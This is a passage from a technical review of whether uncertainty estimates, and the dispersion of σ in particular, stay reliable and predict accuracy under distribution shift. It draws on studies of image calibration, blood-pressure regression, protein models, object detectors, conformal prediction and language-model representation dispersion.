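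Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that models encounter in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used eight tasks with natural shifts, including new mammography scanners, different staining in tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models and found that ensembles of three were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction they applied.

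Roschewitz and colleagues also found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data, were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Their comparison of different model sizes indicated that the improvement came from the earlier training rather than the number of parameters.

They added outlier data, photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data for fitting the correction. Surprisingly, this gave single models the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with the extra images did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones was usually enough. For ensembles, adding them often made calibration worse.

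A plausible reason is that the textures lead the correction to lower confidence on all inputs. That would help a single model that is overconfident under shift, but an ensemble's averaged probabilities are already less extreme, so lowering its confidence further can make it underconfident. Lower confidence on all inputs would also explain why better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Similarly, correcting each ensemble member before averaging worked better on shifted data, while correcting the averaged prediction worked better on familiar data in most tasks.

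Because of this trade-off, results on familiar data are weak evidence about the third premise. A model that is somewhat underconfident on its ordinary test set will score worse on a benchmark, but that underconfidence may be what keeps it calibrated when the data shift.

### Ranking that outlasts accuracy

These image studies mostly examine whether confidence is at the right level. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* also examines ranking, and has the most encouraging result. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, uncertainty kept picking out wrong answers while accuracy collapsed, and abstaining on the most uncertain images improved accuracy by more when the corruption was severe. The one exception among the 18 methods was a specialised detector of unfamiliar images, which also couldn't tell right from wrong answers on clean images.

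The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by a similar amount but calibration and the ability to pick out wrong answers also got worse. The benchmark attributes this difference to the wide range of images in ImageNet, which makes corrupted images less unfamiliar to a network trained on it. That fits the benefit of foundation models, but the two experiments also used different network designs, so the breadth of the data may not be the whole reason.

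The benchmark compared calibration only at the mildest of the five corruption levels, while Ovadia and colleagues covered all five. Its report that calibration on ImageNet was robust to corruption therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their results. The finding about ranking holds at every level.

The retinal study had more mixed results. Strong noise and blur, combined with a fourfold loss of resolution, destroyed most of the segmentation's overlap with the correct vessel mask, while the uncertainty's AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell from 0.765 to 0.655. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* describes these as relative losses of 75% and 14%. The 14% figure understates the decline, because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and the uncertainty therefore lost about 42% of its advantage over guessing.

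Most users would care more about the mild version of the same shift, where the uncertainty ranking had already lost most of its value. With slight noise and blur, overlap fell by about a third, to 0.517, and the AUROC fell to 0.648, marginally lower than under the strong shift. Passing the most uncertain quarter of each image to a person cut the error rate by only 7.9%, compared with 45.6% on clean images.

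The same kind of model did much better on photographs from two other collections, with different cameras and patients. Overlap fell from 0.791 to about 0.73 on both, but the AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 on one and 0.835 on the other. These AUROC differences are too small to interpret, since in a separate check on the training images the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 depending on which images were held out. In this comparison, a realistic change of camera and patients did little visible harm to the ranking.

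### Blood pressure and proteins

Two studies of regression, where the model predicts a number and σ has its usual meaning, also used realistic shifts. In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate blood pressure from the optical pulse signal that a wearable sensor records. They used recordings from 1,158 people for training, then tested the networks on new people from the same source and on four outside datasets.

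The table shows results for systolic pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), from networks with a learned variance output. Each figure is the median of five training runs, and the percentages are increases over the familiar source.

| Test data | Mean absolute error | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 12.83 | 10.92 |
| 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory | 13.59 (+6%) | 11.13 (+2%) |
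| 1,195 intensive-care patients | 18.70 (+46%) | 11.67 (+7%) |
| 10,793 people, the largest outside dataset | 19.78 (+54%) | 12.20 (+12%) |
| 218 people with cardiovascular disease | 19.33 (+51%) | 12.58 (+15%) |

σ rose on every outside dataset, so the second premise holds here, but it rose far too little. It was also too small from the start. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8σ, so an error of 12.83 mmHg calls for a σ of about 16. On the people with cardiovascular disease the correct σ would have been about 24, roughly twice what the networks gave.

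An ensemble of five networks responded more strongly. On the same people, the disagreement among its members rose from 3.96 to 10.69 mmHg, while its error rose from about 12.3 to 16.8 mmHg. Its score for 95% prediction intervals was 131, compared with 193 for the single networks (lower is better).

Recalibration on familiar patients also helped, mainly where σ had been very inaccurate. Networks with dropout and no variance output gave a σ of about 1 mmHg for errors of more than 12 mmHg. On the largest outside dataset, a correction that Moulaeifard and colleagues had fitted to familiar patients lowered these networks' interval score from 825 to 174. The correction fixed a fault present on both familiar and outside patients, but it could not fix the further miscalibration that the shift had added. The corrected score was still 2.1 times as high as on familiar patients, although the error was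 only 1.7 times as large. If the intervals had widened in proportion to the errors, the two ratios would have been about the same.

Moulaeifard and colleagues scored intervals, not ranking, so their results don't show whether the larger σ values still went to the worse estimates. Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, measured both. They compared seven methods, five of them based on neural networks, for predicting properties such as stability or binding from a protein's sequence. Their harder tests imitate how laboratories collect data. In one, the model trains only on variants with a single mutation and has to predict the properties of variants with several.

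The pattern was nearly the reverse of the one for molecules. On two of the three protein datasets, errors grew substantially with the size of the shift, but the miscalibration area usually grew only slightly. Ranking was poor from the outset. Some correlations between σ and the error were negative, and on the hardest tests the correlation was near zero for most methods. Networks with a learned variance were among the best at ranking under mild and moderate shift, but were among the methods that failed under strong shift. Greenman and colleagues point out that this is to be expected of a method for estimating noise in the data.

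Calibration can hold up in this way if σ rises by a similar amount for every input. On one of the two datasets, the intervals typically widened as the shift increased. One model in the earlier worked example raised σ uniformly, to √20 for every shifted input. Such a model can help in deciding whether to trust a whole batch of predictions, but not which predictions within the batch to trust.

### Why the results differ

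The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The image studies test whether uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones, while the protein study tests whether σ ranks errors by size, which is harder. Rasmussen and colleagues found that even perfectly correct σ values rank errors only loosely, so a correlation near zero, though still a failure, may be a smaller drop than it looks.

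The kind of shift probably matters more. Uncertainty still ranks errors well when a shift magnifies the errors a model already made, but less well when it introduces unrelated ones. Magnification seems to explain the results on retinal photographs from other collections, where *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* attributes the stable ranking to errors that concentrate where the model was already uncertain. Noise and blur can damage any part of an image, including parts that used to be easy. A protein model trained only on single mutations can't learn from them how mutations interact, so on variants with several mutations, much of its error comes from a source that its σ was never trained to reflect. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tested it by separating the old errors from the new.

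Calibration depends on how far σ rises, and therefore on how σ is produced. Ensembles were the best calibrated in both large image studies and improved calibration for blood pressure. But in the protein study they were often among the most accurate networks and also among the worst calibrated, and on new scaffolds their σ was still too small. The results for ImageNet and the foundation models suggest that broader training data helps with both calibration and ranking.

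A Cv measured on familiar data captures none of these factors. The blood-pressure networks' Cv on familiar data was fixed before anyone tested them on outside patients, yet they were about as well calibrated on the healthy volunteers as on familiar patients, and much worse on the other three datasets. No figure from the familiar data alone could have predicted both outcomes, because the difference lay in the patients and the recordings. Cv might still distinguish between two models that face the same shift, but the missing test would have to make that comparison.

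## Whether better uncertainty makes a model more robust

The fourth premise is that a model with dependable σ is more robust. This is hard to support for accuracy robustness, because a prediction error is the difference between the prediction and the true value, and σ is not part of that calculation. Two models that make the same predictions make the same errors on every input, before and after any shift, even if one has a far better σ.

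In their molecular experiment, Scalia and colleagues attached an epistemic, an aleatoric and a total σ to the same dropout predictions, so the error on new scaffolds was the same whichever σ they used. Among the three methods, dropout had the smallest proportional growth in error. Its Cv was the highest of the three for the epistemic σ, which supports the claim that greater dispersion signals robustness, but the lowest for the total σ, which contradicts it.

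σ can affect accuracy only during training, so improving it afterward, for example by rescaling, does not make the predictions more accurate. In mean-variance estimation, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is (μ − y)/σ², so an input with a large σ has less influence on the network's weights. This can improve accuracy if the input is noisy, but it can reduce accuracy if the input is only difficult, because the network learns less from it.

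### Object detectors on sketches and tattoos

A model's uncertainty can respond strongly to a shift while its accuracy falls sharply. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) took three networks that find and label objects in images, fine-tuned them on ordinary photographs, and tested them on the same kinds of object in bad weather and as paintings, handmade versions, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. The accuracy score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the results with Monte Carlo dropout.

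| Detector | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, tattoos | Entropy, photographs | Entropy, tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 (−76%) | 0.796 | 1.569 (+97%) |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 (−69%) | 0.0092 | 0.0112 (+22%) |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 (−69%) | 0.0936 | 0.1247 (+33%) |

Faster R-CNN had by far the largest rise in entropy and the largest proportional loss of accuracy. Its absolute loss was the smallest, but only because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Müller and colleagues take the small rises in entropy in the other two models as a sign of overconfidence.

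The entropies are not directly comparable, though. Faster R-CNN's is calculated from one set of class probabilities that add up to 1. The other two detectors give each class its own yes-or-no probability, and their entropy is averaged over all the classes, most of which are unrelated to the object. If those classes contributed a constant amount of entropy, the percentage increase would be smaller.

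Comparing results within each detector avoids this problem. Besides dropout, the team tried stochastic depth, which switches off whole blocks of layers at random. To measure how well the uncertainty estimates ranked errors, they discarded the most uncertain detections step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest.

| Detector | Ranking score on photographs, dropout → stochastic depth | Accuracy on tattoos, dropout → stochastic depth |
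|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.680 → 0.741 | 0.064 → 0.054 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.668 → 0.778 | 0.156 → 0.148 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.726 → 0.784 | 0.137 → 0.135 |

In all three detectors, stochastic depth ranked errors better on familiar images but was slightly less accurate on tattoos. The differences in accuracy are small, and the settings for two of the detectors seem to have differed between the two tests, so these results aren't evidence that better uncertainty does harm. But they also show no sign of the benefit that the fourth premise requires.

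These figures measure average uncertainty and how well uncertainty ranks errors, but not Cv. Faster R-CNN's average entropy could have doubled because every detection became more uncertain or because a few became much more uncertain, and the dispersion would be very different in those two cases.

### Abstention and the joint score

A good reply to all this is that the whole system often matters in practice, and a system can use σ to pass doubtful cases to a person or give a wider interval.

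The earlier worked example shows how abstention can limit error after a shift. Half the inputs had errors with spread 1 and half with spread 3, and a shift doubled both. A system that accepts a prediction only if σ is at most 3 accepts everything before the shift, with a root-mean-square error of 2.2. After the shift, if the model doubles its σ values to 2 and 6, the system accepts only the easier half, and the error is 2. If the model leaves σ unchanged, the system still accepts everything, and the error is 4.5.

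Variation in σ is useful here because the model that gave every shifted input a σ of √20 would have had all its predictions rejected, including the usable ones. However, the responsive and unresponsive models both have a Cv of 0.5 on the old inputs, so we can't use Cv to tell which of them would protect the system. Protecting the system also means losing half the answers.

The joint score in the Shifts benchmarks measures this kind of benefit. It is the area under the error-retention curve, which tracks the average error as correct answers replace the most uncertain predictions first, so lower is better. With the inputs numbered from smallest σ to largest, and squared error as the measure, it is approximately

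$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i^2\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right).$$

An error gets almost full weight if its σ is among the smallest and almost none if its σ is among the largest. If σ is unrelated to the errors, the score is half the mean squared error, because the weights average one half. Dividing the score by the mean squared error therefore gives a rough measure of how much σ helped, with 0.5 meaning that σ was useless and lower values meaning that it was better.

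*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) applied the score to models that predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, draft, the weather and similar data. Alongside real measurements, it used a physics model to generate 2.5 million artificial examples in which every combination of conditions within set ranges was equally likely. Ships rarely go fast in storms, so a network trained on real voyages may learn a false connection between speed and weather. Testing on these examples exposes it.

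The paper compared three kinds of neural network with a symbolic model from DeepSea, a shipping-technology company. One was a variational network, which learns a distribution over its weights. Each ensemble had ten members. The last column is the joint score column divided by the squared error column.

| Model | Root-mean-square error (kW) | Joint score (10⁵ kW²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1,487 | 5.27 | 0.24 |
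| Dropout | 1,526 | 5.39 | 0.23 |
| Variational | 1,458 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| Symbolic | 1,213 | 4.55 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 1,427 | 4.20 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 1,498 | 4.97 | 0.22 |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 1,446 | 4.32 | 0.21 |
| Ensemble of symbolic models | 1,204 | 4.41 | 0.30 |

The symbolic models generalized best, with a mean squared error 29% below that of the plain ensemble. Yet the plain and variational ensembles had better joint scores than the symbolic ensemble, and a single variational network scored about the same as a single symbolic model. The plain network and both dropout versions scored worse.

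So good uncertainties can make up for less robust accuracy, at least by this score. The low ratios may slightly overstate the quality of the networks' σ. If a network's errors are concentrated in a few very unfamiliar conditions, removing those cases improves its score more than it would for a model whose errors are spread evenly, even if both rank their errors equally well. The symbolic model also did worst on the real measurements, where its error on shifted data was well above every network's.

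The difference between robustness and good uncertainty estimates is even clearer in the benchmark's medical task, where networks marked multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The shifted scans came from hospitals outside the training data. Leaving dropout on and averaging five runs of a network made the predictions worse, lowering the overlap score on the shifted development scans from 48.35% to 44.70%. Yet the joint score, which assesses predictions and uncertainties together, improved from 8.76 to 6.77. Part of that improvement may come from a change of uncertainty measure, since Malinin and colleagues used entropy for the single networks and a measure of disagreement for the averaged runs.

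It is unclear how far this carries over to practice. The curve assumes that a correct answer is freely available for each rejected prediction, and the area averages over every rejection rate from none to all. For a clinic that can recheck only 5% of its cases, only one end of the curve matters. Malinin and colleagues say that they did not test anyone acting on the uncertainties, and that they don't know how a route planner should use them or how best to show them to a doctor.

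### Buying coverage with wider sets

The other way to act on uncertainty is to widen the intervals. Conformal prediction, which Kasa and colleagues adjusted by entropy, also works for numerical predictions. It uses labelled examples that the model did not train on to find the distance q within which 95% of the model's errors fall. The interval for each new input is then μ ± q, where μ is the model's prediction. About 95% of new true values will fall inside their intervals, provided the new data come from the same distribution as the labelled examples.

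Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended the guarantee to shifts up to a chosen size. They leave the model alone and ask how badly any shift of size ρ could reduce coverage. One of their measures of size is the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in probability. The worst shift moves probability from covered cases to uncovered ones, and coverage of β can then fall to

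$$\beta-\sqrt{\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)} .$$

Setting β so that this expression equals 0.95 guarantees 95% coverage after the shift. The required β is 96.8% for ρ = 0.01, 98.6% for ρ = 0.1 and 99.8% for ρ = 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals become 9%, 26% and 56% wider, respectively. Heavier tails would make these increases larger.

This protection makes every interval wider, whether or not a shift occurs. The guarantee comes from that extra width and does not depend on dispersion. An interval of μ ± q has the same width for every input, which corresponds to a Cv of zero, and its coverage still holds for any shift within the limit. Dividing each error by σ before choosing q would make the widths vary, which may well be more useful. Guarding against shift would then multiply all the widths by the same factor and leave their Cv unchanged.

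Cauchois and colleagues tested their robust prediction sets on real shifts, using new test images that other researchers had collected by the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Standard conformal prediction sets contained the correct label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets contained the correct label more often in both cases and were "not substantially larger".

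The weak point is the choice of ρ, because nobody knows how large a future shift will be. Cauchois and colleagues estimate ρ from variation within the existing data, by looking for directions in which the model already does worse. They describe this as a heuristic and call the right level of robustness an open question. If the actual shift is larger than ρ, coverage can fall below the target, though their theory still gives a lower bound on it.

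Later work confirms that greater protection against shift comes with larger prediction sets. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that standard conformal prediction lost coverage everywhere. Methods that allow for a shift kept more coverage, but their typical set grew steeply with the size of shift they assumed, towards a set containing every class. All the methods got worse as the corruption increased. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled data from the new setting to reduce the loss of coverage, which also results in larger sets.

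Knowing more about the possible shifts allows smaller prediction sets that still protect against them. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) assumes that labelled data is available from several sources and that new inputs will come from one of them or a mixture. Its prediction sets keep their coverage in every such case and can be about as small as sets built for a single source. The method doesn't help with data from a hospital or climate that nobody has sampled.

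### Ensembling as a common cause

Models with better uncertainty estimates could still be more accurate under shift, even if neither causes the other. Ensembling is the obvious common cause. Malinin and colleagues chose ensembles for the original Shifts benchmark because they improve both. Each member picks up different spurious correlations from the training data, and averaging the members' predictions partly cancels these out.

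The identity for ensemble disagreement makes the link exact. Averaged over a dataset, it becomes

$$\text{ensemble's squared error}=\text{members' average squared error}-\text{mean}(\sigma^2),$$

where σ² is the variance of the members' predictions. The disagreement that serves as the uncertainty is also the amount by which averaging reduces the squared error. For members of a given accuracy, more disagreement therefore means a more accurate ensemble. But the gain depends on the overall size of the disagreement. Doubling every σ, with equally accurate members, would quadruple the gain without changing Cv.

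In the Shifts weather task, temperature error rose under shift by 1.00 °C for a single decision-tree model and by 0.85 °C for the ensemble. In the lesion task, ensembling the better of two network designs raised the overlap score on the shifted development scans from 51.60% to 53.46% and cut the joint score from 6.17 to 1.52. That design also beat the other on both measures without ensembling, so architecture can also be a common cause of improvement in both.

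Across such models, good uncertainty estimates would be correlated with accuracy under shift, and Cv might be correlated with both. In the molecular experiment, the ensemble and bootstrapping had a higher total Cv than dropout and smaller errors on new scaffolds. A common cause would produce this pattern, and giving the dropout predictions a more dispersed σ would not make them more accurate.

Testing whether σ itself matters requires holding the predictions fixed and changing only σ, which cannot change accuracy. A correlation might still help users choose between models, since a good indicator needn't be a cause. But it would probably be weaker among models of one type, such as ensembles of the same size and design, and users often have to choose among such models.

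### How far a classifier can change before its answer does

Some researchers have tried to measure the robustness of each prediction directly. They calculate how wrong a classifier's probabilities could be before its answer would change, rather than estimating how uncertain the classifier is. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, argue that this avoids having to estimate uncertainty under distribution shift, which they consider close to hopeless because a model has no information about how far the new data differ from the old.

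Their simplest measure applies to classifiers that estimate the joint probability of a class and a set of features. Let p₁ be that probability for the predicted class and p₂ for the runner-up. Now mix the classifier's distribution with some other distribution, giving the other one a weight of ε. The most damaging choice puts all its probability on the runner-up with these same features. The answer changes once (1 − ε)p₂ + ε reaches (1 − ε)p₁, that is, at

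$$\varepsilon=\frac{p_1-p_2}{1+p_1-p_2} .$$

Two inputs can have the same ordinary uncertainty but different values of ε. For example, a classifier may favour one class over another by three to one for both inputs, so their entropies are equal. If the first combination of features has a probability of 4%, the joint probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, and ε is about 2%. If the second is a hundred times rarer, its ε is only 0.02%. Unusual inputs therefore count as fragile even when their class probabilities are just as decisive, which may be why the measure works well under shift.

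Detavernier and De Bock tested the robustness measure on artificial data with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each class. They also tested a local version, which perturbs each of the classifier's component probabilities separately. They used training sets of 25 to 100 examples and increasing shift, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the predictions that each measure rated most reliable. Five standard uncertainty measures got worse with less data and more shift. Both robustness measures held up better and were competitive even without shift.

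Results on real data were more mixed. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets. With naive Bayes, the local measure ranked the predictions best on 6 datasets. When they cut the training set to 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of its feature values, the local measure was best on 9. The simpler global measure was best on only one, even then. Because this setting combined a small training set with shift, the results don't show how much of the increase was due to shift.

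The two kinds of measure also contain different information. With naive Bayes, a weighted average of the rankings from the global measure and an uncertainty measure did better than either alone on 8 of the 14 datasets. On four others, the best weighting found gave robustness no weight. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier, 2025) treats the weights as an estimate of how much each source of unreliability matters in a given dataset.

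These results count against the third premise as well as the fourth, since they are further cases in which a shift damages the ranking by uncertainty. They don't show that any classifier is more accurate under shift, because "robust" here describes a single answer that would stay the same under a change in the model's probabilities, and such an answer can be wrong. They also don't involve Cv or, so far, deep networks. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), the newest extension, adds other kinds of perturbation for naive Bayes and for a relative of random forests.

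A version that would work for neural classifiers does exist. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, measure how far the odds between any two events may change before the answer does. The result needs only the probabilities of the top two classes given the input:

$$\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1} .$$

The measure is 0.5 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and 0.9 for 0.2 and 0.02. Because it is a ratio, the rarity of the input cancels out, and the measure loses the sensitivity to unusual inputs that the joint probabilities provided. A network that is wrongly confident on a shifted image will therefore get a high robustness value. Lassance and De Bock warn that their measure may favour overconfident predictions, and they recommend calibrating the classifier first.

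## Other kinds of spread that do predict accuracy under shift

Researchers have compared other kinds of spread, some also called "dispersion", with performance under shift across many models, a test that is missing for Cv. Several of these measures predict performance well. Most come from work on estimating a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels, so they must be computable from the inputs and the model alone.

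Such a test can evaluate one model on many test sets and check whether the quantity is higher where the model is more accurate, or evaluate many models on one test set and check whether the quantity identifies the more accurate ones. The strong form of the claim about Cv compares models, so a quantity that only works for comparing test sets would be a poor precedent for it.

### How evenly a classifier uses its classes

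Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, measured how evenly a classifier's predictions are spread across classes, a property they call dispersity. They calculated the entropy of the shares of images in the whole test set for which each class was the top prediction. With k classes, this entropy ranges from zero, when every image gets the same class, to log k, when every class gets the same number of images.

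Under shift, the features of many different images often form a few clusters, and the classifier then assigns most images to a few classes. If the true classes are balanced, such uneven predictions must include mistakes. With ten equally common classes, for example, a classifier that puts half the images in one class is wrong on at least 40% of all images.

Deng and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, which consists of 95 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images. For all four networks they examined, the rank correlation between dispersity and accuracy was above 0.95.

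Predictions spread evenly across classes can still be wrong, since a classifier that guesses at random also uses every class equally. Deng and colleagues therefore preferred a measure that also reflects confidence. They arranged the class probabilities in a matrix with one row per image and took its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when the predictions are confident and spread across many classes. Averaged over six ImageNet networks, a linear fit on the nuclear norm explained 97.9% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.979), compared with 92.4% for the best measure based on confidence alone. On images of 200 bird species, the figures were 98.9% and 72.7%.

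Dispersity can take any value while Cv stays at zero. Suppose a classifier gives its top class a probability of 90% on every image and splits the rest equally among the other classes. Every prediction then has the same entropy, so Cv is zero. But the predictions may be spread evenly across the classes or all be the same class.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to comparisons between models. It defined dispersity slightly differently, as the entropy of the average predicted probabilities. The table gives the rank correlations of this dispersity, average confidence and the nuclear norm with the models' performance.

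| Test data | Class entropy | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants of CIFAR-10, average | 0.836 | 0.592 | 0.858 |
| Six variants of ImageNet, average | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet-A, one of those six | −0.554 | 0.754 | 0.839 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 0.581 | 0.192 | 0.772 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | −0.415 | 0.912 | 0.876 |

On the wildlife photographs, which cover 182 classes of very unequal size, models with more evenly spread answers tended to be less accurate. To see how this can happen, suppose one of ten classes makes up 91% of a test set and the other nine make up 1% each. A perfect classifier reproduces those shares, so its class entropy is 0.50. A classifier that guesses at random has a class entropy of 2.30, the highest possible.

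Deng and colleagues also made test sets from ImageNet-C progressively less balanced. For the network they tested, class entropy performed poorly at every level of imbalance, while the nuclear norm stayed reliable as long as the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common class. They suggest that dispersity could still help on unbalanced data if the user knew the true mix of classes, because the user could then compare the network's predictions with that mix instead of an even one.

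They add that their approach does not carry over directly to regression, which has no classes. The closest equivalent in regression is probably the spread of the model's predictions μ. This differs from the spread of σ, since a model can give every input the same σ while its predictions vary widely.

### How far apart the classes lie inside the network

A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses a class. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measured how far apart the classes lie in this feature space. They grouped the test images by predicted class, found the centre of each group, and compared it with the centre of all the images. With m_j images in group j, their dispersion score is

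$$\text{score}=\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j\,\lVert \mu_j-\bar\mu\rVert^2}{k-1},$$

where μ_j is the centre of group j and μ̄ the overall centre. (Here μ is a position in feature space, not a prediction.)

Classes that lie further apart should be easier to tell apart. For two equally common classes separated by a distance Δ, defined in a suitable way, the error of the best possible classifier is at most

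$$\frac{2}{4+\Delta}.$$

This ceiling falls from 50% when Δ is 0 to 12.5% when Δ is 12. But it applies to the true classes and the best classifier, while the score uses classes predicted by a network that may be far from the best. So the formula gives a reason to use the score but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The score predicted error on corrupted images very well, with an average R² over three networks of 0.972 on CIFAR-10, 0.962 on CIFAR-100 and 0.970 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The best of the other methods that needed no further training reached 0.847 on TinyImageNet. That method measures how far the shifted features lie from the training features, which can be a poor guide to accuracy. Xie and colleagues found two corrupted test sets at almost the same distance from the training data, 223.4 and 224.0, on which the same network's accuracy was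 61% and 47%.

They also measured the spread of the images within each group, expecting tight groups to go with high accuracy, but this spread was largely unrelated to the error. Two kinds of spread computed from the same images in the same feature space can thus differ greatly in how well they predict accuracy.

The dispersion score worked better than class entropy when classes were unbalanced, mainly because it weights each group by its size. On unbalanced versions of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its R² was 0.959 and 0.968 for two networks, but only 0.675 and 0.748 without the weights.

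The score failed on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Xie and colleagues fitted a line relating the score to performance on corrupted images, then used it to predict performance on adversarial ones. The mean squared error was 1.359, worse than for the four other label-free methods, whose errors ranged from 0.847 to 0.933. Grouping the images by their true classes instead of their predicted ones reduced the error to 0.483, but on corrupted images the two groupings had given almost the same results.

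This is because corruption blurs the groups together, while an adversarial change moves images into the wrong group and pushes the groups further apart. The network's features then look better separated, even though more of its answers are wrong.

Each R² is computed for one network over many corruptions, so these experiments compare test sets. The raw score is unsuitable for comparing networks, because doubling all of a network's features and halving the weights of its last layer raises the score by log 4, or about 1.4, without changing any prediction. The features would first need to be normalized in some way. Xie and colleagues normalized them in tests on natural shifts, such as a change from photographs to drawings, and the average R² was lower in those tests, between 0.836 and 0.855.

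### How spread out a language model's representations are

Language models have no fixed set of classes to separate, but they do turn each text into an internal vector. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* takes the final-layer vectors of N texts and averages the cosine distance over all pairs:

$$\bar D=\text{average over pairs of }\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\right),$$

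where θ_ij is the angle between the vectors of texts i and j. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The model computes its probabilities for the next word from this vector. If two different contexts have nearly the same vector, the model must make nearly the same prediction for both, so its vectors must be somewhat spread out for its predictions to differ between contexts. The passages that a model predicted better had more widely spread vectors, across several model families and in encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers.

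The experiment on correct answers sorted a model's answers into right and wrong, then drew sets of 100 questions with a chosen share of right answers, from none to all, and measured the dispersion of each set. The table shows part of the results for three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuAIL tests reading comprehension.

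| Questions | Model | None right | Half right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 0.043 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| MMLU | 3B | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.153 |
| MMLU | 8B | 0.080 | 0.119 | 0.140 |
| QuAIL | 1B | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.194 |
| QuAIL | 3B | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| QuAIL | 8B | 0.066 | 0.081 | 0.089 |

In every row, dispersion rises with the share of right answers. But each row covers a single model, so the comparison is between sets of questions. The trend may partly reflect the questions themselves, for instance if a model's wrong answers are concentrated in a few subjects with similar questions.

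Across rows, raw dispersion does not indicate which model is better. On MMLU, the 3B model has higher dispersion than the 8B model at the same share of right answers. On QuAIL, the smallest model has the highest dispersion throughout. Even on questions it got entirely wrong, its dispersion is more than twice the 8B model's on questions the 8B model got entirely right.

For one model on one dataset, the relationship is close enough to be useful. The paper fitted a curve to a labelled fifth of MMLU, chose the curve's form on another tenth, and predicted accuracy on sets drawn from the remaining questions to within about 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. It describes this curve as specific to the model and the domain. A separate check for distribution shift on three datasets, including QuAIL, found the same upward trend on unfamiliar kinds of question, though it was weak on one of them. The check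 did not test whether models with more dispersed representations lose less accuracy when the questions change.

To choose between models, the paper uses a different quantity, computed from the fixed token vectors in a model's output layer. For mathematics, it adds the average distance between the vectors for digits to the average distance between those vectors and the vectors for everyday words. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.95 between this sum and accuracy on a mathematics test for a group of Qwen models. The distances it lists for eight of these models support that only among models of the same size. Across all eight, the rank correlation is about 0.43 with Euclidean distance and 0.14 with cosine distance. The evidence is better for a single model during training. Over 30 checkpoints of Olmo-7B, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for mathematics and 0.95 for code.

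One advantage of representation dispersion over the dispersion of σ is that changing it during training can change the predictions. In the paper, training a small GPT-2 model with an extra penalty that squeezed its representations together raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 83.0 to 101.7. Pushing the representations apart lowered perplexity slightly, to 82.0. Both tests used the kind of text the model had trained on, so they concern accuracy in general rather than robustness to shift.

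### How often separately trained networks disagree

With disagreement between models, the link runs the other way, and more spread goes with lower accuracy. If two classifiers give an image different classes, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

$$\text{disagreement}\le \text{error}_1+\text{error}_2 .$$

Two classifiers that disagree on 30% of images must have an average error of at least 15%. But agreement doesn't guarantee low error, because both classifiers can make the same mistake, as models in the ensembles of interatomic potentials often did.

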